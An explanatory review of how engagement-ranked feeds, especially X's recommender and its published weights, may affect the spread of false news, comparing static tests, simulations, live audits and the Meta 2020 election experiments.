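# Engagement-ranked feeds and the spread of false news: static tests and feedback-loop models compared

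## Feeds, false news and two ways of testing

An engagement-ranked feed is a list of social media posts ordered by how the platform predicts each user will react to them. These reactions, or engagement, are actions the platform can record, such as clicks, likes, shares, replies and viewing time. The software that selects and orders the posts is a recommender. Critics hold that such feeds help false news spread, because people react quickly to stories that surprise or enrage them. Others find that ranking adds little to what users would have seen anyway. Researchers also disagree about how to test recommenders. The usual tests examine a recommender at one moment, on fixed data, while a working recommender keeps learning from behaviour that its own earlier choices helped produce. If harm builds up over many rounds of this learning, a test at one moment could miss it.

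Recommenders are older than social media feeds. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, trace them to the 1990s, when GroupLens suggested news items that like-minded readers had rated highly. Modern feeds work mostly from observed behaviour rather than explicit ratings, using examples of what people chose to predict what they will choose next. X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its system for outsiders to follow a post through it.

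### One post on its way through X

X released much of its recommendation code on March 31, 2023. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) reconstruct how the system selects posts. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user follows. The rest come from accounts the user doesn't follow, through services that map communities of users and who interacts with whom. A small, low-compute model called the light ranker then thins the pool. (X's documentation places this model inside the search index that supplies posts from followed accounts, so some thinning may happen before the pool is gathered.) The remaining posts go to the heavy ranker, a neural network that takes in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For each post, it estimates separate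 probabilities that the user will reply, repost, like, click on the author's profile, watch the video or respond negatively.

A last step turns those probabilities into one number:

S = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of action k, and wₖ is the weight X gives that action. Posts with a higher S appear higher in the feed. In 2023 a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. X released a new version of the system in January 2026 and published its weights that August. The reply weight had fallen to 5.0, and the other two were unchanged.

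Take two invented posts. Post A is an alarming headline that many people like or pass on with one tap. Post B asks about a town's school budget, and fewer people like it but more of them answer. Suppose the ranker makes these predictions for one user:

| | 2023 weight | August 2026 weight | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 13.5 | 5.0 | 1% | 3% |
| Repost | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 2% |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% | 8% |
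| Score, 2023 weights | | | 0.385 | 0.465 |
| Score, August 2026 weights | | | 0.300 | 0.210 |

The budget question ranks above the headline under the old weights but below it under the new ones. In 2023, a rise of one percentage point in the predicted chance of a reply added as much to a post's score as a rise of 27 points in the predicted chance of a like. In August 2026, it added as much as a rise of 10 points. The example was deliberately chosen to be near the point where the order reverses. Li and Gao found that the new weights barely changed the order across a large set of real posts.

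The full August list covers many more actions. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian-language news report on the release, gives a weight of 20 for copying a post's link, 5 for quoting it and −234 for reporting it. Each weight is multiplied by the probability that one particular viewer will take the action, not by the number of times others have already taken it. X added a note to the code the next day to correct readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score. If the ranker estimated a 1-in-2,000 chance that our user would report Post A, the post's score would fall by 0.117, to 0.183, and the budget question would again rank above it.

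*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer went through the August code with the help of AI, describes several further adjustments that follow the sum. The system multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account. It lowers the scores of second and later posts by the same author, and it reorders the list so that similar posts do not cluster. For original posts between people who follow each other, the reply weight rises from 5 to 20.

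X also keeps changing the weights. According to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model, the weight on likes was 0.708 by early December 2026, and the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 since August. Elon Musk said in October that X was developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) noted that the effect on feeds was unclear. A finding about "X's algorithm" should therefore state the date of the version it covers. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 system because the posts in their data come from 2024.

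A post's reach can't be predicted from the ranking formula alone, because it also depends on how users respond to the post and what the recommender then does with their responses. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but their audience might have grown by less than double or more than fourfold. X also withheld the trained models and user data, for privacy reasons, so nobody outside the company could run the system and see why a given post appeared. Researchers have had to build imitations or experiment on real users.

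### Labelling false news

False news is content that resembles news but makes false claims. To count it, a researcher needs labels for claims or publishers.

Labels on claims come from fact-checkers, who investigate a story and publish a verdict. Researchers then track the posts that carry the story. This method measures the right thing, but it is slow and yields little data. Fact-checkers review only a fraction of what people post, and they have good reason to pick stories that are already spreading, so checked falsehoods probably overstate how far the ordinary falsehood travels. A recommender also can't use a verdict when it first scores a new post because, as Li and Gao point out, nobody has ruled on the post yet.

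Labels on publishers are available immediately. Li and Gao compared the links in 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election with two lists. One was Iffy+, which merges several lists of fake-news and unreliable sites. The other was their own selection of mainstream outlets, most of which the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check scores highly for factual reporting. Only 2.2% of the posts received a label: 0.82% low-credibility and 1.38% high-credibility. Nine in ten posts contain no link, so the count misses rumours spread as plain text or doctored pictures. Publisher labels also misclassify some posts. An accurate weather report from an unreliable site counts as low-credibility, a mistaken story in a respected newspaper counts as high-credibility, and a post that links to a hoax to mock it is grouped with posts from people who believe it.

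A "low-credibility source" is therefore a proxy for false news, and sometimes an imprecise one. Extreme content and low diversity are even weaker proxies. A feed can become angrier or more repetitive without any change in its share of false claims, so studies of outrage or narrow feeds are weak evidence about false news, though people often cite them for that purpose.

### Amplification needs a baseline

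To amplify a post is to give it more exposure than it would otherwise have had, so measured amplification depends on the baseline chosen. Suppose 12 of every 100 posts in someone's ranked feed link to low-credibility sources. The figure is 10 in a chronological feed of all recent posts from the accounts this person follows, 1 in a random draw from the whole platform, and 20 among the articles the person opened last month. The ranking has amplified low-credibility sources by a factor of 1.2 relative to the chronological feed and 12 relative to the random draw, but has reduced them by 40% relative to the person's own reading.

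Each baseline suits a different question. Experimenters often use the chronological feed because platforms can actually offer it. In one such comparison, by Gauthier and colleagues, with nearly 5,000 X users, the algorithmic feed showed more conservative and activist posts and ranked traditional news outlets lower (summarised in Nature Asia, 2026). This result concerns politics and does not settle whether the algorithmic feed carried more falsehoods. A chronological feed is hardly neutral, because it gives more space to accounts that post often and draws on the accounts a user follows, some of which X's own follow-recommendation service suggested. A random draw avoids that problem but produces a feed nobody would want to read. Past reading comes closest to what a person wants, but earlier recommendations shaped some of it.

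Li and Gao use another baseline, comparing X's weighted sum with scoring rules they designed, which hold a post back unless the ranker predicts replies or quotes. They find that X's formula gives low-credibility posts an advantage relative to those rules. Such posts still received only about a third as many impressions on average as posts linking to mainstream outlets.

### Five kinds of test

Tests of a recommender differ in how much of the system they allow to move.

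| Test | What can change while it runs |
|---|---|
| Static test | Nothing |
| One-step estimate | The ranking rule, once |
| Single simulated cascade | The ranking rule, and the responses one post collects |
| Loop with retraining | The trained model as well, round after round |
| Loop with changing people | Also users' tastes, or what publishers produce |

In a static test, the researcher either hides part of a fixed record of clicks and checks how well the recommender predicts it, or counts the low-credibility items in the lists the recommender produces. The test needs few resources, and anyone with the data can repeat it. Researchers can use it to compare how many unreliable sources different recommenders put in their top ten, but not to measure how the lists affect users, because no user sees them.

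A one-step estimate measures the immediate effect of a change in the ranking rule on exposure, keeping the users and the trained model fixed. The swap between Post A and Post B was a one-step estimate done by hand.

Simulating a cascade adds users' responses to the test. Li and Gao convert each post's score into a number of exposures. A post with the median score gets about 101, and higher scores get proportionally more, up to a cap of 50,000. A post with twice the median score therefore gets about 202. If the ranker estimates a 30% chance of a like, that post can expect about 61 likes, provided it is among the 22% of posts that can attract any reaction in the simulator. The simulator varies the count randomly around that figure and spreads the likes over 24 hours according to a timetable. But likes in the third hour do not increase the post's exposure in the fourth, and the ranker never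 trains on them. Li and Gao therefore describe their estimates, including those for cascade size, as one-step effects.

In a feedback-loop model, the recommender orders a feed, simulated users click, and the recommender trains on those clicks before ordering the next feed. This repeats for many rounds. In the simplest version, the users' tastes stay fixed, so any drift in what they see must come from the system's learning. One danger is popularity bias, the tendency to recommend whatever already has many interactions. At the extreme, one item can fill nearly the whole feed, a state called takeover.

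Users change too, and Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* that designers should model this mathematically, with two equations: one for how recommendations alter a user's inner state, and one for how the user's behaviour alters the recommender. Their toy example involves boredom. A user's attention at the next step is half their present attention plus the quality of the video just shown, and watch time is quality multiplied by attention. With quality at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform then cuts quality to 0.5, watch time drops at once to 1, so a one-step estimate would put the loss at half. But attention then falls to 1.5, then 1.25, and on towards 1, which brings watch time down to about 0.5, a lasting loss of three quarters.

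Publishers adapt as well, but Dean and colleagues note that most simulators leave them out and treat the supply of content as given. X provides an example of what these simulators miss. The weight of 20 that it gives a copied link has been public since August, and Mick reports that by December the code named a check for "copy link bait", posts that ask people to copy the link. X had also built labels for posts that fish for replies. The stated effect is that predicted replies stop counting towards the score, though Mick could not confirm that the ranking already applied this.

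A feedback loop does not necessarily make things worse. If users tire of alarming headlines and press "not interested", the feed should show them fewer after later training. Whether things get better or worse depends on what users do and which of their actions the system counts, which is a reason to run the loop instead of guessing the result.

Experiments on live platforms don't fit neatly into the table. Real users can change during the experiment, and in the study by Gauthier and colleagues the political effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed, which a static test could not have detected. But a few thousand participants are too few to alter what X's model learns from everyone else or what publishers decide to write, so an experiment of that size can miss changes in the platform.

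### What a log of clicks records

All of these tests rely at some point on logs of past behaviour, which are already shaped by what the old recommender showed people. Suppose two posts are equally appealing, and 10% of the people who see either one click on it. If the old system showed the first post 900 times and the second 100 times, the log would hold 90 clicks for the first and 10 for the second. A model that learns from click counts would rate the first post nine times as high, and a static test on the same log would give the model a good score for doing so.

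Dividing clicks by exposures fixes this example, but only if someone recorded the exposures. Castells and Jannach note that data of this type usually contain no negatives. An entry is either a 1, for a click or a purchase, or missing, and a missing entry may mean that the user saw the item and passed over it or that the item never appeared. Li and Gao's election data include each post's total impressions, but not who saw it. The median post had 17 impressions and drew no replies, reposts or quotes, which is very little evidence of its appeal. Li and Gao raise the same objection to earlier research on how misinformation spreads, because a pattern in observed sharing may come from human attention or from how the platform distributed exposure. Their own simulator still partly has this problem, since they trained its ranker on engagement that X's ranker had helped produce.

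Better code would not remove this bias. Narayanan observes in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that two different algorithms trained on the same data generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Exploration, which means showing some items partly at random to learn about them, does help. If a platform records the chance each item had of appearing, an analyst can correct for uneven exposure afterwards. X does a little of this. Its August code can lift one post with fewer than 1,000 impressions, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. The post can then gather some clicks, but the ranker still determines the exposure of everything above it.

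## The view that engagement ranking favours false news

Critics of engagement ranking argue that false news draws more of the reactions that a platform rewards. A ranker trained on past reactions learns to predict which posts will draw them, and the platform shows those posts to more people. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The ranker can favour false stories without identifying them as false, as long as some feature of them, such as the wording or the type of account, correlates with likes and reposts.

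Hardly anyone disputes that posts with higher predicted engagement get more exposure, because X's formula ranks posts by those predictions. People disagree about whether false news draws more of the reactions the formula rewards, and about how much the ranking increases its spread beyond what users would have shared anyway.

### Sharing before the ranked timeline

Critics usually cite *The spread of true and false news online*, by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), as evidence about reactions. The researchers traced about 126,000 rumour cascades on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. A cascade is an original tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets (now called reposts), so a story that ten people post independently starts ten cascades. The researchers found the cascades by collecting replies that linked to one of six fact-checking sites, tracing each reply back to the tweet it answered, and gathering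 all of that tweet's retweets. They labelled the cascades using the six organisations' verdicts, which agreed with one another 95–98% of the time.

True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false story, even after the researchers adjusted for the original poster's followers, activity, account age and verified status. People who spread false stories tended to have fewer followers, so larger followings can't explain the difference.

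Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that novelty might explain why false news spreads further than true news. They compared the rumours with tweets that a sample of about 5,000 users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days, and the false rumours differed more from those tweets. Replies to false stories also contained more words of surprise and disgust. Fact-checkers choose what to check, and the falsehoods they choose might be unusually popular. To partly address this concern, the team had three students rate a second set of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checker had covered, and found nearly the same pattern.

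However, Twitter began ranking its main timeline only in early 2016, after most of the study's eleven years had passed. The study is good evidence that people preferred to share falsehoods, but it is not evidence that a ranking algorithm made this worse. Vosoughi and colleagues attribute the difference to human behaviour.

The 2018 study reported that false stories travelled through longer and more branching chains of retweets than true ones, which suggested that they spread in a different way. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, compared only cascades of the same size and found that the differences in shape disappeared. A larger cascade can be deeper and wider, so the results on depth and breadth mostly reflect the larger size of false cascades. This does little to weaken the argument about ranking, which requires only that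 people share false stories more often.

More recent data support the claim about engagement, though for sources and not for individual stories. Mosleh, Allen and Rand (2025), in *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, analysed more than ten million posts on seven platforms. When the same user linked to both lower-quality and better news sites, the lower-quality links drew more engagement, even on left-leaning platforms. Comparing posts by the same user matters because mainstream newspapers have huge followings, so a simple average across all accounts would mix the effect of a large audience with the effect of reliable reporting.

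### How likes can stand in for replies

Li and Gao tried to find the part of X's system that turns this difference in engagement into a difference in exposure. They blame the weighted sum that combines the system's predictions into one score in the last step. They call the problem "engagement fungibility", meaning that the sum treats different kinds of engagement as interchangeable. Under the 2023 weights, 27 predicted likes count as much as one predicted reply, so a post that few people are likely to answer can make up the difference with likes.

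They divide engagement into fast and slow reactions. Likes and reposts are fast because they take one click, often without any reading. Replies and quotes are slow because the user has to write something. The distinction comes from dual-process theory in psychology, which separates quick, automatic judgement from effortful thought. If unreliable sources get more of their engagement from fast reactions, an additive score gives them exposure that they wouldn't get under a rule that required replies.

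Li and Gao looked for this pattern in the labelled posts from their 2024 election data. They compared only posts with the same total engagement, because mainstream outlets draw more engagement overall. This left 3,116 posts from low-credibility sources and 6,853 from high-credibility ones.

| Average per post | Low-credibility | High-credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Reposts | 3.7 | 3.2 |
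| Likes | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Replies as a share of replies, reposts and quotes | 33.0% | 46.4% |

The percentages in the last row leave out likes, by far the most common reaction. If we divide the average number of replies by the average total of all four actions, we get about 12% compared with 15%. The direction is the same, but the underlying difference is half a reply per post.

The ranker that Li and Gao trained on X data learned the same pattern. It predicted that the low-credibility posts in this comparison were less likely than the others to get a reply (23.8% against 28.2%) but slightly more likely to get a like or a repost.

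### The threshold gate

Their remedy is to multiply the additive score S by a number between 0 and 1, which they call a gate:

S′ = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / c)

S_slow is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes. The platform chooses the threshold θ, and c sets how abruptly the gate opens. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 when S_slow is at the threshold and approaches 1 when S_slow is well above it. In the main test, θ was 1 and c was 0.5.

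The alarming headline (Post A) and the school budget question (Post B) can serve again as an example, with the 2023 weights. This time the headline is more popular, with a predicted 50% chance of a like and 12% chance of a repost, but still a 1% chance of a reply. Post B is unchanged, and neither post is likely to be quoted.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from replies | 0.135 | 0.405 |
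| Additive score | 0.505 | 0.465 |
| Gate | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Gated score | 0.076 | 0.108 |

In the ordinary sum, the extra likes and reposts rank the headline above the budget question, but the gate moves it back below. Further likes would still raise the headline's score, but each would add only 15% of what it usually does.

Li and Gao drew 2,500 posts of each credibility class and simulated each scoring rule 100 times. The threshold gate and two other rules that favour predicted replies and quotes all reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts relative to mainstream ones. Halving the reply weight, with no gate, raised it slightly.

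They call the first result "narrowing the credibility gap", where the gap is the average exposure of low-credibility posts minus that of high-credibility posts. Low-credibility posts already get less exposure, so the gap is negative, and "narrowing" it here means making it more negative. The gate therefore extends the lead that mainstream outlets already have.

Li and Gao also searched for better weights, trying 2,083 ways of dividing the weight among the four actions. Of these, 74.3% widened the gap, meaning that low-credibility posts gained ground, and only 1.0% achieved at least half of the gate's effect. The best weighting achieved 74.6% of that effect, but it counted only quotes, which would produce a very different feed. Among weightings that kept X's order of posts nearly intact, the best achieved 24.3%. Li and Gao conclude that adjusting the weights is not enough and that a platform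 has to change the form of the rule. But replies already hold 13.5 of the 17 points of weight in their version of the formula, so many of the alternatives must take weight away from replies, which makes it less surprising that most of them widened the gap.

The size of the gate's benefit depends on how it is measured. The simulator scales each post's score against the median score, so a gate that lowers the median increases the exposure of every post that passes it. Li and Gao therefore also held total exposure constant. The share that went to low-credibility posts then fell, in relative terms, by 5% with θ at 1 and by about 8% with θ at 2. Judging by how much the mainstream share rose, low-credibility posts started with roughly 44% of the exposure, and an 8% cut would take them to a little over 40%. The test used equal numbers of low-credibility and mainstream posts, but low-credibility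 posts make up only 0.82% of the whole collection, so few users would notice the change in their own feeds.

The gate also did not change which posts were in the top tenth by score, and most of the reordering happened in the middle of the ranking. A platform would welcome this because it protects the most engaging part of the feed, but it limits what the gate can do about viral false news, since an unreliable story that had already reached the top tenth would stay there. Attention on X is highly concentrated. Among the labelled original posts that Li and Gao used to check their simulator, the most-viewed tenth received 98.1% of all impressions.

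### How much the substitution explains

Some of Li and Gao's results suggest that likes standing in for replies is only part of the problem. They tried setting the weights on likes and reposts to zero, so that the score contained only replies and quotes and nothing could stand in for them. This achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect.

They also built a placebo gate, which opens for predicted likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. If the real gate worked only by penalising posts that depend on quick reactions, the placebo should have done nothing or backfired. Instead, its effect was 12.1 exposures smaller than the real gate's 37.8, or about two-thirds as large. A likely reason is that the ranker predicts more engagement of most kinds for mainstream posts, so any rule that demotes posts with low predictions will tend to favour them. Li and Gao reply that the two gates demote opposite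 types of post, since the real gate pushes down posts that rely on likes and reposts, while the placebo lifts them. The mix of reactions therefore matters, but it seems to account for the smaller part of the shift in exposure.

The weights make this plausible. When a reply has a weight of 13.5, likes and reposts contribute only about a seventh of the average score of the low-credibility posts in the matched comparison. With the August 2026 weights and the same predictions, they would contribute about a quarter. But when Li and Gao ran the simulator with the newer weights, low-credibility posts showed no statistically detectable gain.

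Treating replies as thoughtful is also an assumption. A reply can be an insult, and Vosoughi and colleagues found that replies to false rumours expressed more disgust than replies to true ones. Li and Gao defend their division of actions into fast and slow by listing the features that go with reply-heavy engagement. The strongest are the number of public lists an author appears on and the author's follower count, which measure prominence at least as well as thought. The gate still worked under three other ways of sorting the four actions, so the result doesn't depend on one classification, but those tests don't show whether people who reply have thought about what they read.

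### Unreliable sources and misleading claims

The gate's effect on low-credibility sources did not extend to misleading claims. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 labelled posts without telling it how credible the linked sources were. The gate demoted posts with misleading claims slightly less than the other posts.

They repeated the check with Community Notes, the fact-checks that X's users write and rate. Their data contained 851 posts with at least one note, and the note writers rated 805 of them misleading. These posts relied less on quick reactions than similar posts without notes, so the gate would again demote them slightly less. This may be because people argue with misleading posts, and the ranker counts the arguments in the posts' favour. Posts that provoke arguments may also be more likely to get a note, which would exaggerate the pattern, but the 400 rated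 posts don't have that problem.

For false news in the strict sense, the theory predicts the opposite. Li and Gao accept the limit and do not present the gate as a misinformation detector. To demote misleading posts without losing most of the original effect, they had to add a text classifier with a small weight, which they trained on the same 400 posts and call a proof of concept. Such a classifier would help against false claims whether or not X kept its additive score, so its success doesn't support the argument about likes and replies.

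### A third of the impressions

Raw impression counts also pose a difficulty for the view that engagement ranking favours false news. In Li and Gao's data, the average low-credibility post received 0.334 times as many impressions as the average high-credibility post, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.51. Their simulator, which used X's additive formula, produced a similar ratio of 0.372. Someone who saw only these figures might conclude that X limits the reach of unreliable sources.

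The two findings are compatible because Li and Gao compare exposure under two ranking rules. They argue that low-credibility posts get more exposure under the existing rule than they would under one that required replies. A fringe website can benefit from the existing rule and still reach far fewer people than Reuters, because total reach also depends on how many followers an outlet has and how often people want to read it.

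Much of the argument then depends on the choice of counterfactual. No platform is known to use the gate, and Li and Gao designed it to require the kind of engagement that low-credibility posts lack. They did not compare X's formula with a chronological feed or with no ranking at all. Their study therefore supports the claim that X could show less low-credibility content with little loss of engagement, but it does not establish whether people see more of that content than they would if X did not rank posts.

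These are also one-step estimates from a ranker that Li and Gao never retrained, so they do not describe a new long-run equilibrium. Their ranker is much simpler than X's, with 18 input features instead of several thousand. The effect of one of the milder gates grew when they trained the ranker on more data, which gives some reassurance that the direction of that effect is right.

### Audits of the live feed

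Researchers who audit real feeds don't need simulated users, but they can't change one part of the system and observe the effect. In *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, Corsi (2023) used impression counts that Twitter had just made available. He collected about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change over two weeks in January 2023, and sorted those with links by the credibility of the linked site. He then divided the tweets into 16 groups, using quartiles of engagement and of the author's follower count, and compared low- and high-credibility tweets within each group.

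Low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 received 19.2% more impressions, and those about climate change received 95.8% more. Most of the difference came from tweets with the most engagement, posted by accounts with the most followers. The difference was also much larger for accounts with the old verified badge, which Twitter used to give to prominent users.

Corsi reads this as a sign that the recommender favoured unreliable sources, and the result is the most direct evidence of its kind from before X released its code. But it fits the chain of argument less well than it seems to, because more impressions at the same level of engagement means fewer reactions per view, and it is not obvious why a ranker that rewards reactions would favour posts that draw fewer of them. The ranker may have overestimated how many reactions these posts would get, or the verified accounts may have had some other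 advantage. Impressions also include views that didn't come from a recommendation. The engagement groups are also coarse. The top quarter combines moderately popular tweets with viral ones, so the low-credibility tweets in it may simply have been more popular than the rest.

Corsi's labels are based on publisher ratings, which don't establish whether a particular story is false. For example, in the combination that drove the result, the low-credibility tweet with the most impressions linked to a *Daily Mail* story about an army unit that had monitored British critics of lockdown.

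Comparing the algorithmic feed with the chronological feed comes closer to isolating the algorithm's effect. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) makes this comparison for Twitter accounts during the 2022 US midterm elections. In the algorithmic feed, low-quality sites made up a larger proportion of the links shown to left-leaning and neutral accounts. There was no detectable difference for right-leaning accounts. But the algorithm also reduced the total number of links, so a larger proportion of low-quality links need not mean that an account saw more of them. For example, if two of the 20 links in a chronological feed go to low-quality sites, and so do two of the ten links in the algorithmic feed, the proportion is twice as high in the algorithmic feed but the number is the same.

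Other audits that critics cite measured something other than false news. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, mixed the two sets, and asked the user about every tweet. The ranked tweets expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, 0.24 more partisanship and 0.24 more hostility towards the other political side. For political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

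This supports the claim that a ranker promotes whatever provokes people, beyond the effect of their own choices about whom to follow. Nobody in the study by Milli and colleagues rated the tweets for accuracy, so extending the result to false news requires assuming that false stories are angrier. Li and Gao's data offer little support for that assumption, at least for their theory about quick reactions. Angry or disgusted language was only weakly associated with repost-heavy engagement, much more weakly than a link to a low-credibility source was.

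Milli and colleagues compared the feeds at one moment, which they say could understate the algorithm's effect. If writers learn that anger gets attention, they will write angrier tweets, and these will appear in the chronological feed as well. Users also tend to follow accounts they discover in the ranked feed, which adds those accounts to the chronological feed used as the baseline. Each process would make the two feeds more alike even as the algorithm's influence grew. They add that some of the short-term changes they measured in users' attitudes may fade, and call for experiments on how feedback loops change the effects.

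Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, audited X in the six weeks around the 2024 election. They ran 120 artificial accounts, some left-leaning, some right-leaning, some balanced and some that followed nobody, and recorded 9.79 million tweets from their "For You" feeds. The feeds concentrated on a small number of popular accounts. Of the 50 users recommended most to each partisan group, some got more exposure than they had in the balanced accounts' feeds and others got less. Those with more exposure gained an average of 37% in left-leaning accounts' feeds and 30% in right-leaning ones, and they tended to share the accounts' politics. Commentators and influencers featured heavily in these recommendations. Ye and colleagues warn that such people may spread misinformation, but they did not rate anyone's accuracy. They also kept the accounts from liking, replying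 or reposting to exclude feedback loops, so the audit measures what X recommends based on whom an account follows and a few profile settings. It does not show how the feed changes once a user begins to react.

### What an engagement-seeking platform would choose

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, offer an economic reason why a company might not change its ranking rule even if it found that the rule helped unreliable content. In their model, an article passes from one user to the next, and each decides whether to share it. These users start with an ideological leaning, enjoy approval from others and dislike being called out for spreading misinformation. They are also more willing to share when others are.

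Acemoglu and colleagues find that when a platform connects mostly like-minded people, an article has a harder time reaching the wider public, but users also face less discipline for sharing something doubtful. Platforms that try to maximise engagement tend to choose this arrangement, known as a "filter bubble". Their incentive to amplify misinformation is especially strong when the content is unreliable and divisive and the public is polarised.

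In the economic model, unlike in Li and Gao's account, the harm comes from the choice of audience, and a platform could cause it with any set of weights on likes and replies. The model also implies a conflict between engagement and accuracy, which Li and Gao did not find. In their simulation, expected engagement per exposure rose by about 17% with θ at 1, because the gate moved exposure towards posts with higher predicted engagement. If that held on the live platform, X could cut the reach of low-credibility sources and still gain engagement. But the 17% is based on the ranker's own predictions, and in the simulator the chance that someone shares a post does not depend on who else will see it. The conflict in the economic model comes from that dependence, so the simulation could not have shown it.

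## The view that feed algorithms add little

Other researchers doubt that ranking explains much of the false news people see. They argue that most users see very little false news, and that the minority who see a lot have usually chosen to, by following the pages and joining the groups that publish it. Friends share much of the rest. On this view, a ranked feed mostly shows users what their own choices would have brought them anyway. Returning to chronological feeds would do little good, and it might do harm because platforms can use ranking to push unreliable sources down.

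Vosoughi and colleagues, who found that people retweeted false stories more often than true ones, also blamed human behaviour, so their finding is compatible with this view. *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* (Reissman, 2024) summarises a similar argument from University of Pennsylvania researchers, who find online misinformation less pervasive than the press and pundits suggest.

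Most of the evidence comes from a joint project by Meta and academics on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election. The academics had the final say over what they published. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Michael Wagner, the project's independent evaluator, called the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

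### Who sees untrustworthy sources

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, measured exposure to content from untrustworthy sources among all active US adults on the two platforms. In the Meta studies, an "untrustworthy source" is a low-credibility page, group, website or public Instagram account that fact-checkers had found publishing misinformation more than once.

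In *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, discusses findings that untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% on Instagram. About 53 million Facebook accounts, or 23% of the total, received nearly 80% of this content. For the most exposed 2.5%, or almost six million accounts, these sources supplied about 60% of the political and social content from pages and groups.

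Older web-browsing data follow a similar pattern. In 2016, visits to untrustworthy websites were fairly rare and came mostly from older adults and political partisans, according to *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Snurb, 2026), a write-up of a conference talk by Ross Dahlke.

We would expect concentrated exposure if a minority sought out such content. But a personalised ranker could also produce it by showing a page more often to people who had clicked on it before, and the platform may even have suggested the page to them originally. The Facebook figures show that exposure is very uneven, but not how much of this comes from users' choices.

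They also cover only the sources that fact-checkers caught. Meta's partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, and software extended such verdicts to about 180 million pieces of content over the year. Anything they missed counted as trustworthy. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the content fact-checkers caught. The 1.1% is therefore a poor measure of how much misleading content people saw.

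Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues also ran an experiment with nearly 16,000 consenting users. For three months around the election, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from half of the participants' feeds. Exposure fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes they tracked on each platform changed measurably, including belief in false claims and the ability to tell true from false. They found no effect among the heaviest consumers either, although the estimates for that group are less precise. As Rizoiu points out in the UTS essay, the change was small for most people, at about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user viewed each day. The experiment tests whether exposure changes beliefs, and its result would be the same whether ranking or friends had caused the exposure.

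### The chronological feed experiment

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of feed ranking in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They recruited about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023) through invitations at the top of people's feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the platform's usual ranking.

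The project's summary, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), gives these figures for the content of the feeds:

| | Average share of feed | Change under the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy sources, Facebook | 2.6% | +68.8% |
| Untrustworthy sources, Instagram | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Political content, Facebook | 13.5% | +15.2% |
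| Political content, Instagram | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| Uncivil content, Facebook | 3.2% | −43% |
| Uncivil content, Instagram | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative, so a Facebook feed with 2.6% of its content from untrustworthy sources would have had about 4.4% in chronological order. People also used the platforms less when the feed was chronological. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the switch cut their time by about a fifth. If they also saw a fifth fewer posts, the number of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by about a third, while the share of such posts rose by about two-thirds.

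After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political knowledge, how far apart people were on the issues, or how much they disliked the other party.

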